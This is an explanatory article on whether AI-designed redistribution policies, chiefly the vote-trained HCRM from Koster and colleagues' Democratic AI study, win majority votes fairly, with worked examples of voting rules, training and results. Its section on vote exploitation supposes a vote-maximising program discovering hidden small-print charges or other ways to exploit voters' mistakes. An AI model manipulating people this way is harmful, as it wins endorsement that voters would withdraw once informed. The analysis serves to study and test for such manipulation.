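# Can AI-designed policies win majority votes without manipulation?

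## What does it mean for a learned policy to win a vote without manipulation?

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people do or report into an outcome. A tax schedule, for example, turns each person's reported income into the amount they owe. Auctions and procedures for counting ballots are also mechanisms. Economists have long designed mechanisms on paper, but the mathematics quickly becomes difficult. They have only partly solved how to auction two items to two bidders, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues note in their review *Deep mechanism design* (2025). Researchers have therefore begun to use computers to search for mechanisms.

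A common search method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to repeat high-scoring behaviour more often. A chess program, for example, can improve by playing itself and counting its wins. A program can learn a rule for sharing money by dividing a common pot among several players and scoring itself by how many of them vote for its division over a rival one. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule trained on votes in this way. A learned policy is a mechanism produced by such training rather than written by a person.

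Mechanism designers worry above all about lying, because the preferences they need to know are private. Suppose two buyers each submit one sealed bid for a painting, and the higher bidder wins. Both have reason to bid less than the painting is worth to them if the winner pays the winning bid, and to exaggerate if the price is fixed in advance. Neither has reason to lie if the winner pays the other buyer's bid. A buyer who values the painting at £100 and faces a rival bid of £80 pays £80 whether they bid £100 or £90, so bidding less saves nothing, and bidding £70 loses the painting. Bidding more than £100 only adds the risk of paying, say, £110 for something worth £100. This kind of auction is strategyproof, which means that no one can ever gain by misreporting their preferences.

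A voting rule is a mechanism whose inputs are ballots and whose output is a winner, a ranking or a lottery over the options. Under a majority vote, an option wins if more than half the voters choose it, as when a committee of nine passes a motion by five to four. With two options that is also strategyproof, since voting for the less-liked one can only help it. With three or more, even the meaning of "what the majority wants" becomes unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates:

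| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

These ballots produce three different winners under three reasonable rules. A has the most first places, eight, although thirteen voters rank A last. C has the fewest first places of the three serious contenders but wins every head-to-head contest, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. That makes C the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century theorist who argued that such a candidate should be elected. His contemporary Borda preferred to add up each candidate's votes from all the head-to-head contests, which puts B first with 44 against 38 for C.

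Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks A, B, C, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner, and that voters in partisan elections can mostly be placed on a left-right scale. When people vote on how to divide a sum of money, their preferences may not fit any single scale.

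Machine learning can be used to design either the policy people vote on or the rule for counting their votes. In the first case, a model might design a scheme for splitting a bonus among staff, who then accept or reject it by an ordinary majority. The scheme might appeal to voters for bad reasons. In the second case, people propose the options and the model designs the counting rule, which might reward voters for lying about what they want.

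### Three kinds of manipulation

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preference to get a better result. Nine friends vote on where to eat. Four want curry, four want pizza, and Ana wants noodles, with pizza as her second choice. If Ana votes honestly, curry and pizza tie, so she votes for pizza and it wins. Myatt (2007) describes the same temptation in elections, where voters should back their favourite if there are two candidates, but may desert a favourite who is expected to do badly if there are three or more. In strategic voting, a voter manipulates the count at the expense of the other voters.

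Training-time gaming happens earlier, while the data are still being collected. Suppose an office canteen records two weeks of lunches, and a program then uses the records to write the permanent menu. One employee likes curry but loves fish, and skips lunch on every curry day to get more fish on the menu. The program infers that curry is unpopular and drops it, even though other employees were happy with it. Manipulating the learner in this way affects everyone who later lives under the policy. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will be used for training may try to sway the result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed systems that learn from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs. They constructed a case in which a single person ruins the policy for the whole group by overstating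 a preference about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about.

In vote exploitation, the voters are the victims. Suppose a sports club's treasurer proposes cutting the monthly fee from £30 to £25, but the small print adds an annual facilities charge of £90. Members vote the proposal through, although the £60 a year they save on the fee is less than the new charge. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives a political example, in which a candidate conceals support for a policy that most voters oppose. A learned policy could exploit voters without anyone having planned it. A program that tries thousands of fee schedules and keeps the ones that attract votes could arrive at the same small-print charge.

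Strategyproofness does not protect against this last danger. The club voted between two options, a case where nobody gains by lying, and every member voted sincerely.

### Why exploitation is hard to pin down

Misreporting can be measured against the preference that the person really holds. Kleine Buening and colleagues can represent the true and reported preferences as two sets of numbers, so manipulation is the gap between them. There is no such gap when a voter is exploited, because the ballot matches what the voter wanted at the moment of voting. The problem arose earlier, from a false belief, a skipped calculation or a desire that someone had planted.

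The votes themselves cannot reveal the fault either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair: a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs produce the same ones. A club member who voted for the new fees may value low monthly bills enough to pay £30 a year for them. Another may have wanted the cheapest membership and not read the small print. In theory, a third could have wanted the most expensive membership, missed the small print, thought the new fees were cheaper, and voted for them because this member always picks the option that looks worse for their goal. More data would not help, because the proof assumes an observer who already predicts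 the person's behaviour perfectly. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because some of the absurd pairs are among the simplest. The observer needs an assumption about which choices count as mistakes, and behaviour alone cannot supply it.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) inferred people's preferences, beliefs and biases jointly from their choices in a simple grid world. But its model specified in advance which errors to look for (false beliefs and a particular form of impatience), and even then a handful of choices often fitted several sets of preferences. The same ambiguity arises for a program that learns from votes, because a policy that serves people well and one that exploits their mistakes can receive the same votes and so the same score.

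Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys accounts based on hidden influence, trickery and pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Nagging and peer pressure, for instance, can be manipulative without being hidden. Under a two-part test from the political theorist Robert Goodin, also discussed there, manipulation must be deceptive and must go against the target's "putative will", the decision they would otherwise have made. The test works when an advertisement turns a voter against a familiar candidate, but it is harder to apply to someone seeing a payout rule for the first time, who may have had no earlier decision to change.

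Definitions of manipulation written for AI are also hard to apply here. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, but a vote-maximising program's objective could be disclosed to every voter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Training on votes clearly supplies the incentive, but intent is harder to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever produces more votes for a candidate, and it lists several answers to whether such an algorithm manipulates anybody. One, from Michael Klenk, is that an influence is manipulative if it is careless about whether it shows people genuine reasons to act. A program scored only on votes fits that description rather well,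 because its score is the same whether it wins a vote with good reasons or bad ones.

### The informed-endorsement test

Much of the dispute concerns what goes on inside the manipulator, so a practical test is better focused on the voter. A policy passes if voters would still choose it once they understood how it works and what it does to them. The closest idea in the philosophical literature is Alan Strudler's suggestion that manipulation works through a chain of events that succeeds only because the target is unaware of it.

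An experimenter could run the test by holding a vote, explaining both options and what each voter would gain or lose under them, and holding the vote again. The club's new fees would presumably lose most of their support in the second vote, though members who prefer low monthly bills would still vote for them. The second vote thus separates these members from those who supported the fees only because they didn't understand them. The test assumes that people's informed choices reflect what they want better than their uninformed ones, which is the kind of outside assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

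That assumption is reasonable but imperfect, because explaining a policy can also influence people. Patients seem more willing to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate, though both descriptions are true. Koster and colleagues, whose players learned each rule by playing under it, ask whether a verbal explanation would have changed the votes, and suspect that the answer could depend on the wording. Giving voters several explanations, some of them written by the policy's opponents, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Some policies may also be hard to explain. Koster and colleagues gave their program no memory, partly so that people could describe the resulting rule in two dimensions. With a larger and more complex network, an experimenter might be able to carry out only half the test, showing voters what they would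 receive but not why.

Other manipulations work even when everyone fully understands them. Noggle's examples include a chairperson who arranges a series of votes to favour one outcome, and legislators who attach such an unappealing amendment to a bill that its supporters vote it down. Everyone involved may see what is going on and still have no better vote to cast. A policy that changes what people want is even harder to judge, because the changed voters will sincerely endorse it, and the test leaves open whether to consult them as they are now or as they were before.

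The test can also raise false alarms. Koster and colleagues did not tell players which rules came from a machine, and they acknowledge that players who knew might have preferred a human referee for that reason alone. If a voter abandons a policy after learning that software wrote it, that does not show that the policy exploited anyone. A collapse in support is therefore decent evidence of exploitation when both sides accept the explanations as fair, but a pass rules out only the kinds of exploitation that depend on ignorance. A majority that fully understands a policy may still use it to take what a minority has, which is an old and serious objection to majority rule but a separate problem from manipulation.

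### Most votes or most majorities

"Winning the vote" can mean two things. Suppose ten groups of five people each choose by majority between a learned policy and the existing rule.

| | Votes for the policy | Vote share | Groups won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 3 of 5 in every group | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 10 |
| Policy Y | 5 of 5 in seven groups, 2 of 5 in three | 41 of 50 (82%) | 7 of 10 |

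A program designed to maximize total votes will choose Y, while one designed to maximize the number of groups won will choose X. Y pleases far more people but loses in three groups. X wins in every group, although two people in each are outvoted.

The same problem arises when political candidates choose platforms. *Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization* (Patty, 2004) models voters whose choices are uncertain. If voter *i* backs a candidate with probability pᵢ, the expected vote share is the average of these probabilities, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, so raising any voter's probability by one percentage point increases the expected share by the same amount. The effect on the probability of victory depends on which voter it is, because each increase is weighted by the chance that that voter's ballot makes or breaks a tie or a majority.

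Suppose three people vote independently on a policy, and the first two each support it with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.1. The first voter's ballot decides the outcome when the other two split, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The third voter's ballot decides it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Raising either voter's probability of support by one percentage point adds a third of a point to the expected vote share, but it increases the chance of victory more than four times as much if that voter is the first. A program that maximises the chance of a majority therefore gains much less from appealing to the third voter.

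Patty had earlier shown, in *Plurality and Probability of Victory*, that the same platform maximizes both vote share and the chance of winning when there are two candidates, nobody abstains, and all voters look alike to the candidates. Outside such special cases, the 2004 result is that the best platform for vote share is almost never the best for the chance of winning. Voters are unlikely to look alike when the platform is a rule for sharing money between richer and poorer players, since the two groups will usually respond to it differently. Koster and colleagues trained their policy on the sum of votes, so the training aimed at a high vote share, and the number of groups in which the policy won a majority has to be checked separately.

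## How is a policy trained to win votes?

Koster and colleagues had people play an investment game for money and built simulated players that copied their play. A program then searched for the sharing rule that won the most votes from the simulated players. The researchers called the learned policy the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM) and put it to a vote among new players.

### The investment game

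Four people play online for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins, called an endowment, and privately decides how many to put into a shared fund and how many to keep. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule called the "referee" divides it among the four. One player, the head player, receives 10 coins a round. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. A player with endowment e who contributes c coins and gets a payout of y earns y + e − c in that round. The coins turn into a cash bonus at the end.

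Each group of four players began with ten practice rounds in which everyone got an equal share of the fund. They then played ten rounds under each of two referees, whom they knew only as A and B, and voted for the one they wanted for four final rounds. After each round under a referee, the screen showed what each player would have got under an equal split next to what the referee gave them. This could have made the equal split look like the natural starting point. Koster and colleagues ran some extra groups with additional practice under a different rule, and report that these players behaved almost identically and still preferred the learned policy.

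The vote was a lottery in which a referee's chance of returning for the final rounds equaled its share of the group's votes. If three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75% chance of playing those rounds under A. Each vote added 25 percentage points to a referee's chances however the others voted, which made the vote strategyproof. Reaching a majority brought no extra reward.

### Three ways to share the fund

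Koster and colleagues compared their policy with three rules that people had already thought of. The names come from political philosophy, and Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007), in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, had earlier used them in an experiment where players produced wealth before dividing it. Write cᵢ for player i's contribution, eᵢ for their endowment and C for the four contributions added together. Write ρᵢ for the fraction of their endowment that the player gave, cᵢ/eᵢ, and P for the sum of the four fractions. The payouts are then:

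- Strict egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × C/4. Everyone gets the same.
- Libertarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × cᵢ. Everyone gets back what they put in, plus 60%.
- Liberal egalitarian: yᵢ = 1.6 × C × ρᵢ/P. Everyone gets a share in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they gave.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the head player contributes 5, and each tail player contributes all 4. The contributions add up to 17, and the fund grows to 27.2. The players have contributed 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, and these fractions add up to 3.5, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the head player gets one seventh of the fund and each tail player gets two sevenths.

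| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The tail players do best under the liberal egalitarian rule, and they have three of the four votes. But the payouts also affect what people contribute in the next round. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins split four ways, so the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the coin, although the group would gain from the contribution. When Koster and colleagues observed 756 people playing under the three rules, contributions fell over time under strict egalitarianism. They rose under the libertarian rule, which returns 1.6 coins to the contributor for each coin given. However, the libertarian rule also preserves the head player's advantage.

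The liberal egalitarian rule has a less obvious weakness. Keep the tail players at 4 coins each, all contributed, and let the head player give c. The fund is then 1.6 × (c + 12), and the head player's share of it is (c/10)/(c/10 + 3), which simplifies to c/(c + 30). The payout is

1.6 × c × (c + 12)/(c + 30).

The head player breaks even when this equals c, which requires 1.6 × (c + 12) = c + 30, or c = 18. The head player has only 10 coins, so every possible contribution loses money. Contributing 5 coins returns 3.9, and contributing 10 returns 8.8. A head player who cares only about money should therefore give nothing. The tail players would prefer the head player to give all 10 coins, which would raise each tail player's payout from 6.4 coins to 8.8.

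The poorer the tail players are, the more the head player must contribute to break even. If each tail player has e coins and contributes them all, the head player breaks even by contributing 50 − 8e coins. That is 34 coins when e is 2, far more than the head player has, but only 2 coins when e is 6. When e is 8 or 10, any contribution makes a profit. Real head players roughly followed this pattern. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, they contributed less when the others were poorer, and in groups where the tail players had 2 or 4 coins each, the head players' contributions stayed flat while the tail players' contributions rose. The policy designer therefore has to please the tail players, who have most of the votes, without driving away the head player, who has the most money to contribute.

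All three rules belong to a larger family with two adjustable numbers, v and w, each between 0 and 1. Koster and colleagues call it the "ideological manifold". Writing c₋ᵢ and ρ₋ᵢ for the average contribution and average fraction among the other three players, the payout is

yᵢ = v × yᵢ(relative) + (1 − v) × yᵢ(absolute), where

yᵢ(absolute) = 1.6 × [w × cᵢ + (1 − w) × c₋ᵢ] and

yᵢ(relative) = 1.6 × (C/P) × [w × ρᵢ + (1 − w) × ρ₋ᵢ].

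The number w controls how much a player's payout depends on their own giving rather than on other people's. The number v controls how much giving is measured as a fraction of the endowment rather than in coins. Setting w = 1 and v = 0 produces the libertarian rule, and setting both to 1 produces the liberal egalitarian rule. At w = 1/4, a player's own contribution counts as much as each of the other three players' contributions, so everyone gets the same payout whatever v is, and the rule is strict egalitarian. Other settings produce rules without familiar names, such as w = 1 and v = 1/2, which would give the head player in the example 5.9 coins and each tail player 7.1.

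### Simulated players

Training HCRM took more than ten million simulated games. A session with real people took 20 to 30 minutes, so Koster and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a human player's contributions. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights.

The network is recurrent, which means it carries information from one round to the next. This lets it react to the history of a game, much as a person might stop contributing after two bad payouts. In each round it takes in 16 numbers: every player's endowment, last contribution, last contribution as a fraction of endowment, and last payout. It then gives a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins that the player can afford, and the simulation draws the contribution at random from these probabilities.

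Using probabilities rather than a single best guess preserves the differences between people. The preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), reports that most head players opened by giving nothing, half or all of their coins. A network that predicted only the average would have produced head players who all gave about half.

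The training data were 4,809 ten-round games from pilot experiments, with many different endowments and sharing rules. In almost half of the games, at least one person had dropped out and a bot making random choices had replaced them. The researchers did not train the network to copy the bots' choices, but the remaining people had still been reacting to the bots. As a check, Koster and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the choices of 384 new people, some of whom played with endowments that did not appear in the training data. Simulated and human contributions had similar patterns. The check was not fully independent, because the researchers also used these people's games to choose the network's settings.

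A harder problem is that people's behaviour depends on the rule they are playing under. To simulate play under a new policy accurately, researchers need data from people who have played under it, but they need the simulation to create the policy. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a general paradox of designing mechanisms for humans. To deal with it, Koster and colleagues trained a policy, tested it on people, added the new games to the data, and trained again. The pilot games therefore included some played under earlier versions of HCRM.

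### From payouts to votes

The simulated players also had to vote, and for this the researchers used a short formula instead of a network. They had noticed in pilot games that the best predictor of a player's vote was the relative payout, which is the payout divided by the player's endowment. Let R(A) be the sum of a player's relative payouts over the ten rounds under referee A, and R(B) the same sum under B. The probability that the player votes for A is

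p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.4 × [R(A) − R(B)])).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two sums are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as they move apart. The slope of 1.4 sets how sharply the curve rises. Koster and colleagues chose that value themselves, but training produced similar policies with a wide range of other values.

Suppose the round in the table above repeats ten times under the libertarian rule and ten times under the liberal egalitarian one. The head player's relative payouts add up to 8 under the libertarian rule and 3.9 under the liberal egalitarian one, so the head player has about a 0.3% chance of voting for the liberal egalitarian rule. Each of the three tail players gets a total of 16 under the libertarian rule and 19.4 under the liberal egalitarian one, so each has a 99.2% chance of voting for the liberal egalitarian rule. The expected number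 of votes for that rule is 0.003 + 3 × 0.992, or about 2.98 out of 4.

That apparent landslide assumes that contributions stay fixed. If the head player instead acts out of self-interest, giving everything under the libertarian rule and nothing under the liberal egalitarian one, a tail player gets 6.4 coins a round under either rule and is equally likely to vote for each. The head player almost certainly votes libertarian, so the expected total for the liberal egalitarian rule falls to 1.5 votes. In simulations where the players could respond to the rules, it won 53.3% of the votes against the libertarian rule, according to Koster and colleagues, or about 2.1 out of 4. A rule's popularity thus depends heavily on how the head player reacts to it, which no vote formula can predict by itself.

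A smooth curve also makes sense because voters are not perfectly predictable. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) made a related assumption in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, which models two parties that compete for votes by moving money between groups. Their condition for a stable outcome requires enough random variation in how voters feel about the parties. Without it, a slightly better offer could swing an entire group at once.

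Dividing by endowment means that it takes fewer coins to win a poorer player's vote. One extra coin over the whole game raises an undecided tail player's probability of support from 50% to 59% if their endowment is 4 coins, but raises an undecided head player's only to 53%. The curve also flattens near 100%, so giving more to players who are already convinced has little effect. The tail players in the example have a 99.2% probability of support, and another coin adds just 0.2 percentage points.

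The evidence for the formula is good but not perfect. In a later statistical analysis of the human votes, Koster and colleagues found that relative payout was the only measure that helped predict votes against every rival they tested. But the absolute number of coins paid out had the stronger statistical signal against two rivals, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. In those two contests, there were also signs that something the analysis left out affected how people voted.

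A more basic gap is that the formula counts payouts from the fund but not the coins a player keeps. A tail player might contribute 4 coins every round under one referee and get 3 back, but keep all 4 under another. The player is poorer under the first referee, yet the formula predicts a near-certain vote for it because the summed relative payouts are 7.5 under the first and 0 under the second. A policy that got players to contribute at a loss could therefore win simulated votes but presumably lose real ones. The main protection against this is that the simulated players copy real people, who tend to stop contributing when it costs them money.

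The same narrowness prevents some kinds of vote exploitation, at least during training. Simulated voters respond only to relative payouts, so the program could not have discovered that a friendly name or a flattering chart wins votes. It could still have found a weakness in how people play, because the network that imitates their contributions reproduces their mistakes too.

### The policy and its rival

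HCRM is a neural network. In each round it takes 12 inputs, which are the endowment, the contribution and the fraction contributed for each of the four players. It outputs four positive shares that add up to one, so it always distributes the whole fund. It has no memory of earlier rounds.

The network also applies the same calculations to every player and every pair of players, so if two players swap seats, their payouts swap too. It therefore can't learn to give a player less because of their seat. It can still treat a rich player differently from a poor one, because its inputs include their endowments.

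The policy's score is its expected vote total, the sum of the four players' predicted probabilities of voting for it, averaged over many games. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later used a similar method to maximise the total amount that players took home from a different game, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. Unlike the vote-trained policy, theirs had a memory.

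A vote needs at least two options, so the program also needed a rival rule to beat. To find the strongest one in their two-parameter family, Koster and colleagues ran a tournament in which rules from across the family met in pairs and simulated players voted between them. The liberal egalitarian rule won. Among nine rules whose results appear in the preprint, it took about 65% of the votes against those that ignored a player's own contribution (w = 0) and about 58% against those with w = 1/2. Its closest competitor was the rule halfway between it and the libertarian one, against which it took 50.6%. It was also the tournament's only Nash equilibrium, meaning if two designers both submitted it, neither could win more votes by switching to another rule in the family.

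There were no cycles in the tournament, such as rule A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so one rule could be called the strongest. HCRM is outside that family of rules, so it could beat the strongest one and still lose to a weaker one. The researchers therefore had to test it separately against the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) later removed the need to choose a rival by training a policy against copies of itself.

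### Following the gradient

Training consisted of 10,000 small adjustments to the network's weights. For each adjustment, the computer simulated 512 games under the current policy and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, with the tail players' endowments ranging from 2 to 10 coins. It paired the games and calculated 2,048 predicted votes, one for each player in each pair. It then estimated the gradient, which is how much the expected vote total would change if each weight went up slightly, and moved the weights in the direction that gained votes.

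Ordinary calculus is enough to compute part of the gradient. If the contributions stay the same, a small change in a weight slightly changes the payouts, which slightly changes the vote probabilities.

The difficulty is that payouts also affect later contributions, which come in whole coins. A slightly more generous payout makes a contribution of 5 coins a little more likely, rather than raising a contribution from 4 coins to 4.01. To handle this, Koster and colleagues used a method from *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), which combines ordinary calculus with a separate estimate for the random steps.

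To see how that estimate works, suppose a head player gives everything with probability q and nothing otherwise, and the policy gets 3 votes if they give and 2 if they don't. The expected total is 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so its slope with respect to q is 1. The computer can estimate this slope without knowing the formula. After each game, it multiplies the votes by the slope, with respect to q, of the log probability of the player's choice. At q = 1/2, that second slope is 2 for giving and −2 for not giving, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6 when the player gives and 2 × (−2) = −4 when they don't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the estimates average (6 − 4)/2 = 1, which matches the slope from the formula.

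However, the individual estimates of 6 and −4 are far from the true value of 1. Subtracting the average number of votes, here 2.5, before multiplying fixes this. The two games then give 0.5 × 2 = 1 and −0.5 × (−2) = 1, with no noise. Some noise would remain in a real game, but Schulman and colleagues note that subtracting the average generally reduces it a great deal. Koster and colleagues subtracted the average for each batch of games.

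The full training formula puts both parts together:

S = J + ⊥(J) × Σᵢ Σₜ log p(⊥(cᵢₜ)).

Here J is the expected number of votes in a game, cᵢₜ is player i's contribution in round t, and p is the probability that the simulated player assigned to it. The computer treats whatever follows the symbol ⊥ as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. The J on its own accounts for the direct effect of payouts on votes. The rest accounts for the indirect effect, in which payouts change what players are likely to contribute later. The sum over rounds starts at round 2 because players make their first contributions before seeing any payouts from the policy.

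This indirect route allows the program to learn that taking too much from the head player eventually loses it the tail players' votes as well. A program that followed only the direct route would treat everyone's contributions as unchanged, which was also the mistake in the 2.98-vote prediction.

After training, Koster and colleagues froze the weights and ran the policy against the three older rules in simulation. They report that HCRM won between 60.5% and 67.5% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, depending on the endowments, and between 52.1% and 60.6% against the libertarian one. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, which it had been trained to beat, it won at most 51.9%.

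## Did people vote for the learned policy?

Real players voted for HCRM somewhat more often, on average, than the simulated players had. Koster and colleagues recruited new people, and each group of four played under HCRM and one of the three older rules, then voted between them. HCRM won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against the strict egalitarian rule, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against the libertarian rule, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers used the most players in the last contest because they expected a close vote, based on the simulations.

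Some groups played under HCRM first and others played under it second. The order matters because people learn as they play. In the earlier experiment with 756 people, everyone played the strict egalitarian rounds first, as practice, so some of the fall in contributions could have come from inexperience. When the researchers varied the order, contributions followed nearly the same pattern.

Four people who have just played together are also likely to vote alike, since one generous or stingy member affects everybody's earnings. Koster and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the real result with 10,000 random reshufflings that preserved the similarity of votes within groups. If players had no preference, the chance of a lead as large as HCRM's would be less than one in 1,000 in each of the three contests.

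The paper reports 2,508 players in these contests, which looks like an error because the votes add up to 3,260. The paper also reports a total of 4,776 people for its first three experiments. Subtracting the other two leaves 3,284 for this one, which is much closer to the number of votes.

### Equal and unequal groups

HCRM's popularity depended on how much poorer the tail players were than the head player. The table gives its share of the vote, calculated from the counts in Koster and colleagues' published charts.

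| Coins per tail player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 65.7% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 61.5% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 59.0% | 51.7% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 61.7% | 64.5% |

These counts don't always match the paper's text. The charts contain 716 votes in the libertarian contest rather than 740. In the two most unequal conditions combined, HCRM's vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule is 47.4% in the text but 48.8% according to the counts. Either way, there was no reliable difference between the two policies.

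With equal endowments, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical. A player who gives half as many coins as another also gives half as large a fraction of their endowment, so both rules return 1.6 coins for every coin contributed. The last two figures in the bottom row therefore come from two runs of the same contest, and they are fairly close.

The equal groups also account for most of HCRM's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. Without them, HCRM has 711 of 1,372 votes (51.8%), only 25 more than half. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that big about one time in eleven, even if every vote were independent.

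This result is weaker than the overall 54.5% suggests, because the hard problem was sharing money between richer and poorer players. HCRM also did worst when the other players were poorest, which is a little surprising. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, that is when the head player has the least reason to contribute, so a better policy should have had the most room for improvement.

### How HCRM shared the money

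HCRM broadly followed the liberal egalitarian rule, but it was much harsher on low contributors. Koster and colleagues found that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of their endowment. What low contributors lost went to the other players.

Suppose four players have 10 coins each. Three contribute everything, and the fourth contributes 2. The fund grows to 51.2 coins. A rule that pays in proportion to contributions gives the first three players 16 coins each and the fourth 3.2. If HCRM gave the fourth player nothing, the others would get about 17.1 each. The fourth player would finish the round with the 8 coins they kept, instead of 11.2.

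The halfway mark describes what happened in real games. It cannot be a fixed threshold, because HCRM applies the same calculation to every player. If four players with equal endowments contribute one coin each, each must get a quarter of the fund, or 1.6 coins. Among players with equal endowments, HCRM can punish a small contribution only when somebody else gives more. Koster and colleagues note that this gives players a strong incentive to compete with one another in contributing.

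Such competition helps keep the fund large, and paying by fraction helps the poorer players catch up. Koster and colleagues measured the first effect by the group's total earnings relative to its endowments, and the second by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. They judged that HCRM balanced the two better than its rivals did.

### Who voted for it, and why

Head and tail players often disagreed. The next table combines the four conditions with unequal endowments, because the two labels don't apply when endowments are equal.

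| Rival | Tail players voting for HCRM | Head players voting for HCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| Libertarian | 76.9% | 21.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 50.4% | 56.0% |

HCRM beat the libertarian rule because the tail players outvoted the head players. When the tail players had 4 coins each, 92 of 108 of them chose HCRM, but only 4 of 36 head players did. The head players had reason to oppose HCRM, since the libertarian rule preserves their advantage.

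Against the liberal egalitarian rule, by contrast, 61% of head players in the most unequal groups voted for HCRM, but only 41% of tail players did. HCRM may have treated head players more gently than the liberal egalitarian rule did to keep them contributing, without making the fund grow enough to compensate the poorest players. The vote counts fit this explanation but cannot confirm it.

Koster and colleagues conclude that people in this kind of game prefer rules that can punish free riders, meaning players who keep their own coins and benefit from what others contribute. The clearest evidence comes from the equal groups, where there was no inherited advantage to correct. Most players in those groups preferred HCRM to the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies, even though both already paid players in exact proportion to their contributions.

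But self-interest could also explain those votes. In the example above, each of the three generous players earns about one extra coin when the fourth gets nothing. They would vote for that policy whether they wanted to punish the free rider or only wanted the extra coin.

Answers to a questionnaire suggest that self-interest mattered most. After voting, players compared the two referees on seven points, including which was fairer, which was better at encouraging collaboration, and which would leave them personally better off. Koster and colleagues found that answers about personal benefit predicted votes far better than any others. Answers about fairness, collaboration and benefit to the group also predicted votes, so people were probably not voting purely out of self-interest. However, some players may have been justifying a vote they had already cast.

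Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian rule, even though that rule is very simple, which is a reason to treat their answers with caution. They may have rated the referee they liked more highly on every question. Or they may have been thinking about their earnings, which are hard to predict under an equal split because they depend so much on what the other three players do.

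### Against human referees

Koster and colleagues also tested whether people could design a policy as popular as the learned one. They recruited 61 former players as referees and trained each for 30 to 60 minutes. The referees took a 14-question quiz and practised on three ten-round games with simulated players, learning after each game how many votes they had won. Before the real contest, they took the quiz again and played a shorter practice game. They earned £2 for every vote from a real player.

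Each referee then shared out the fund for a new group, which also played under HCRM. The head player had 10 coins and the tail players had 4 each. There were 244 new players, and Koster and colleagues report that 62.4% of those who voted chose HCRM. Most of its support again came from tail players. Among them, 69% voted for it, compared with 45% of head players.

Speed does not seem to explain the result. Players might have preferred a referee that decided instantly, as a computer can, so the researchers delayed HCRM's decisions. HCRM took about 40 seconds on average, while the human referees took 33.

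The human referees were less willing to give a head player a low payout. They also gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of a small endowment. In general, their payouts depended less on what people had contributed, so players had less to gain by contributing instead of free riding.

The human referees and HCRM each had an advantage. The referees could remember earlier rounds and respond to a player who kept free riding, while HCRM saw only the current round. But HCRM had trained on millions of simulated games, and the referees had played three games and a short refresher. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of sharing things fairly. Yet HCRM won only 51.8% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at the same endowments, so a simple formula was apparently harder to beat than a trained person.

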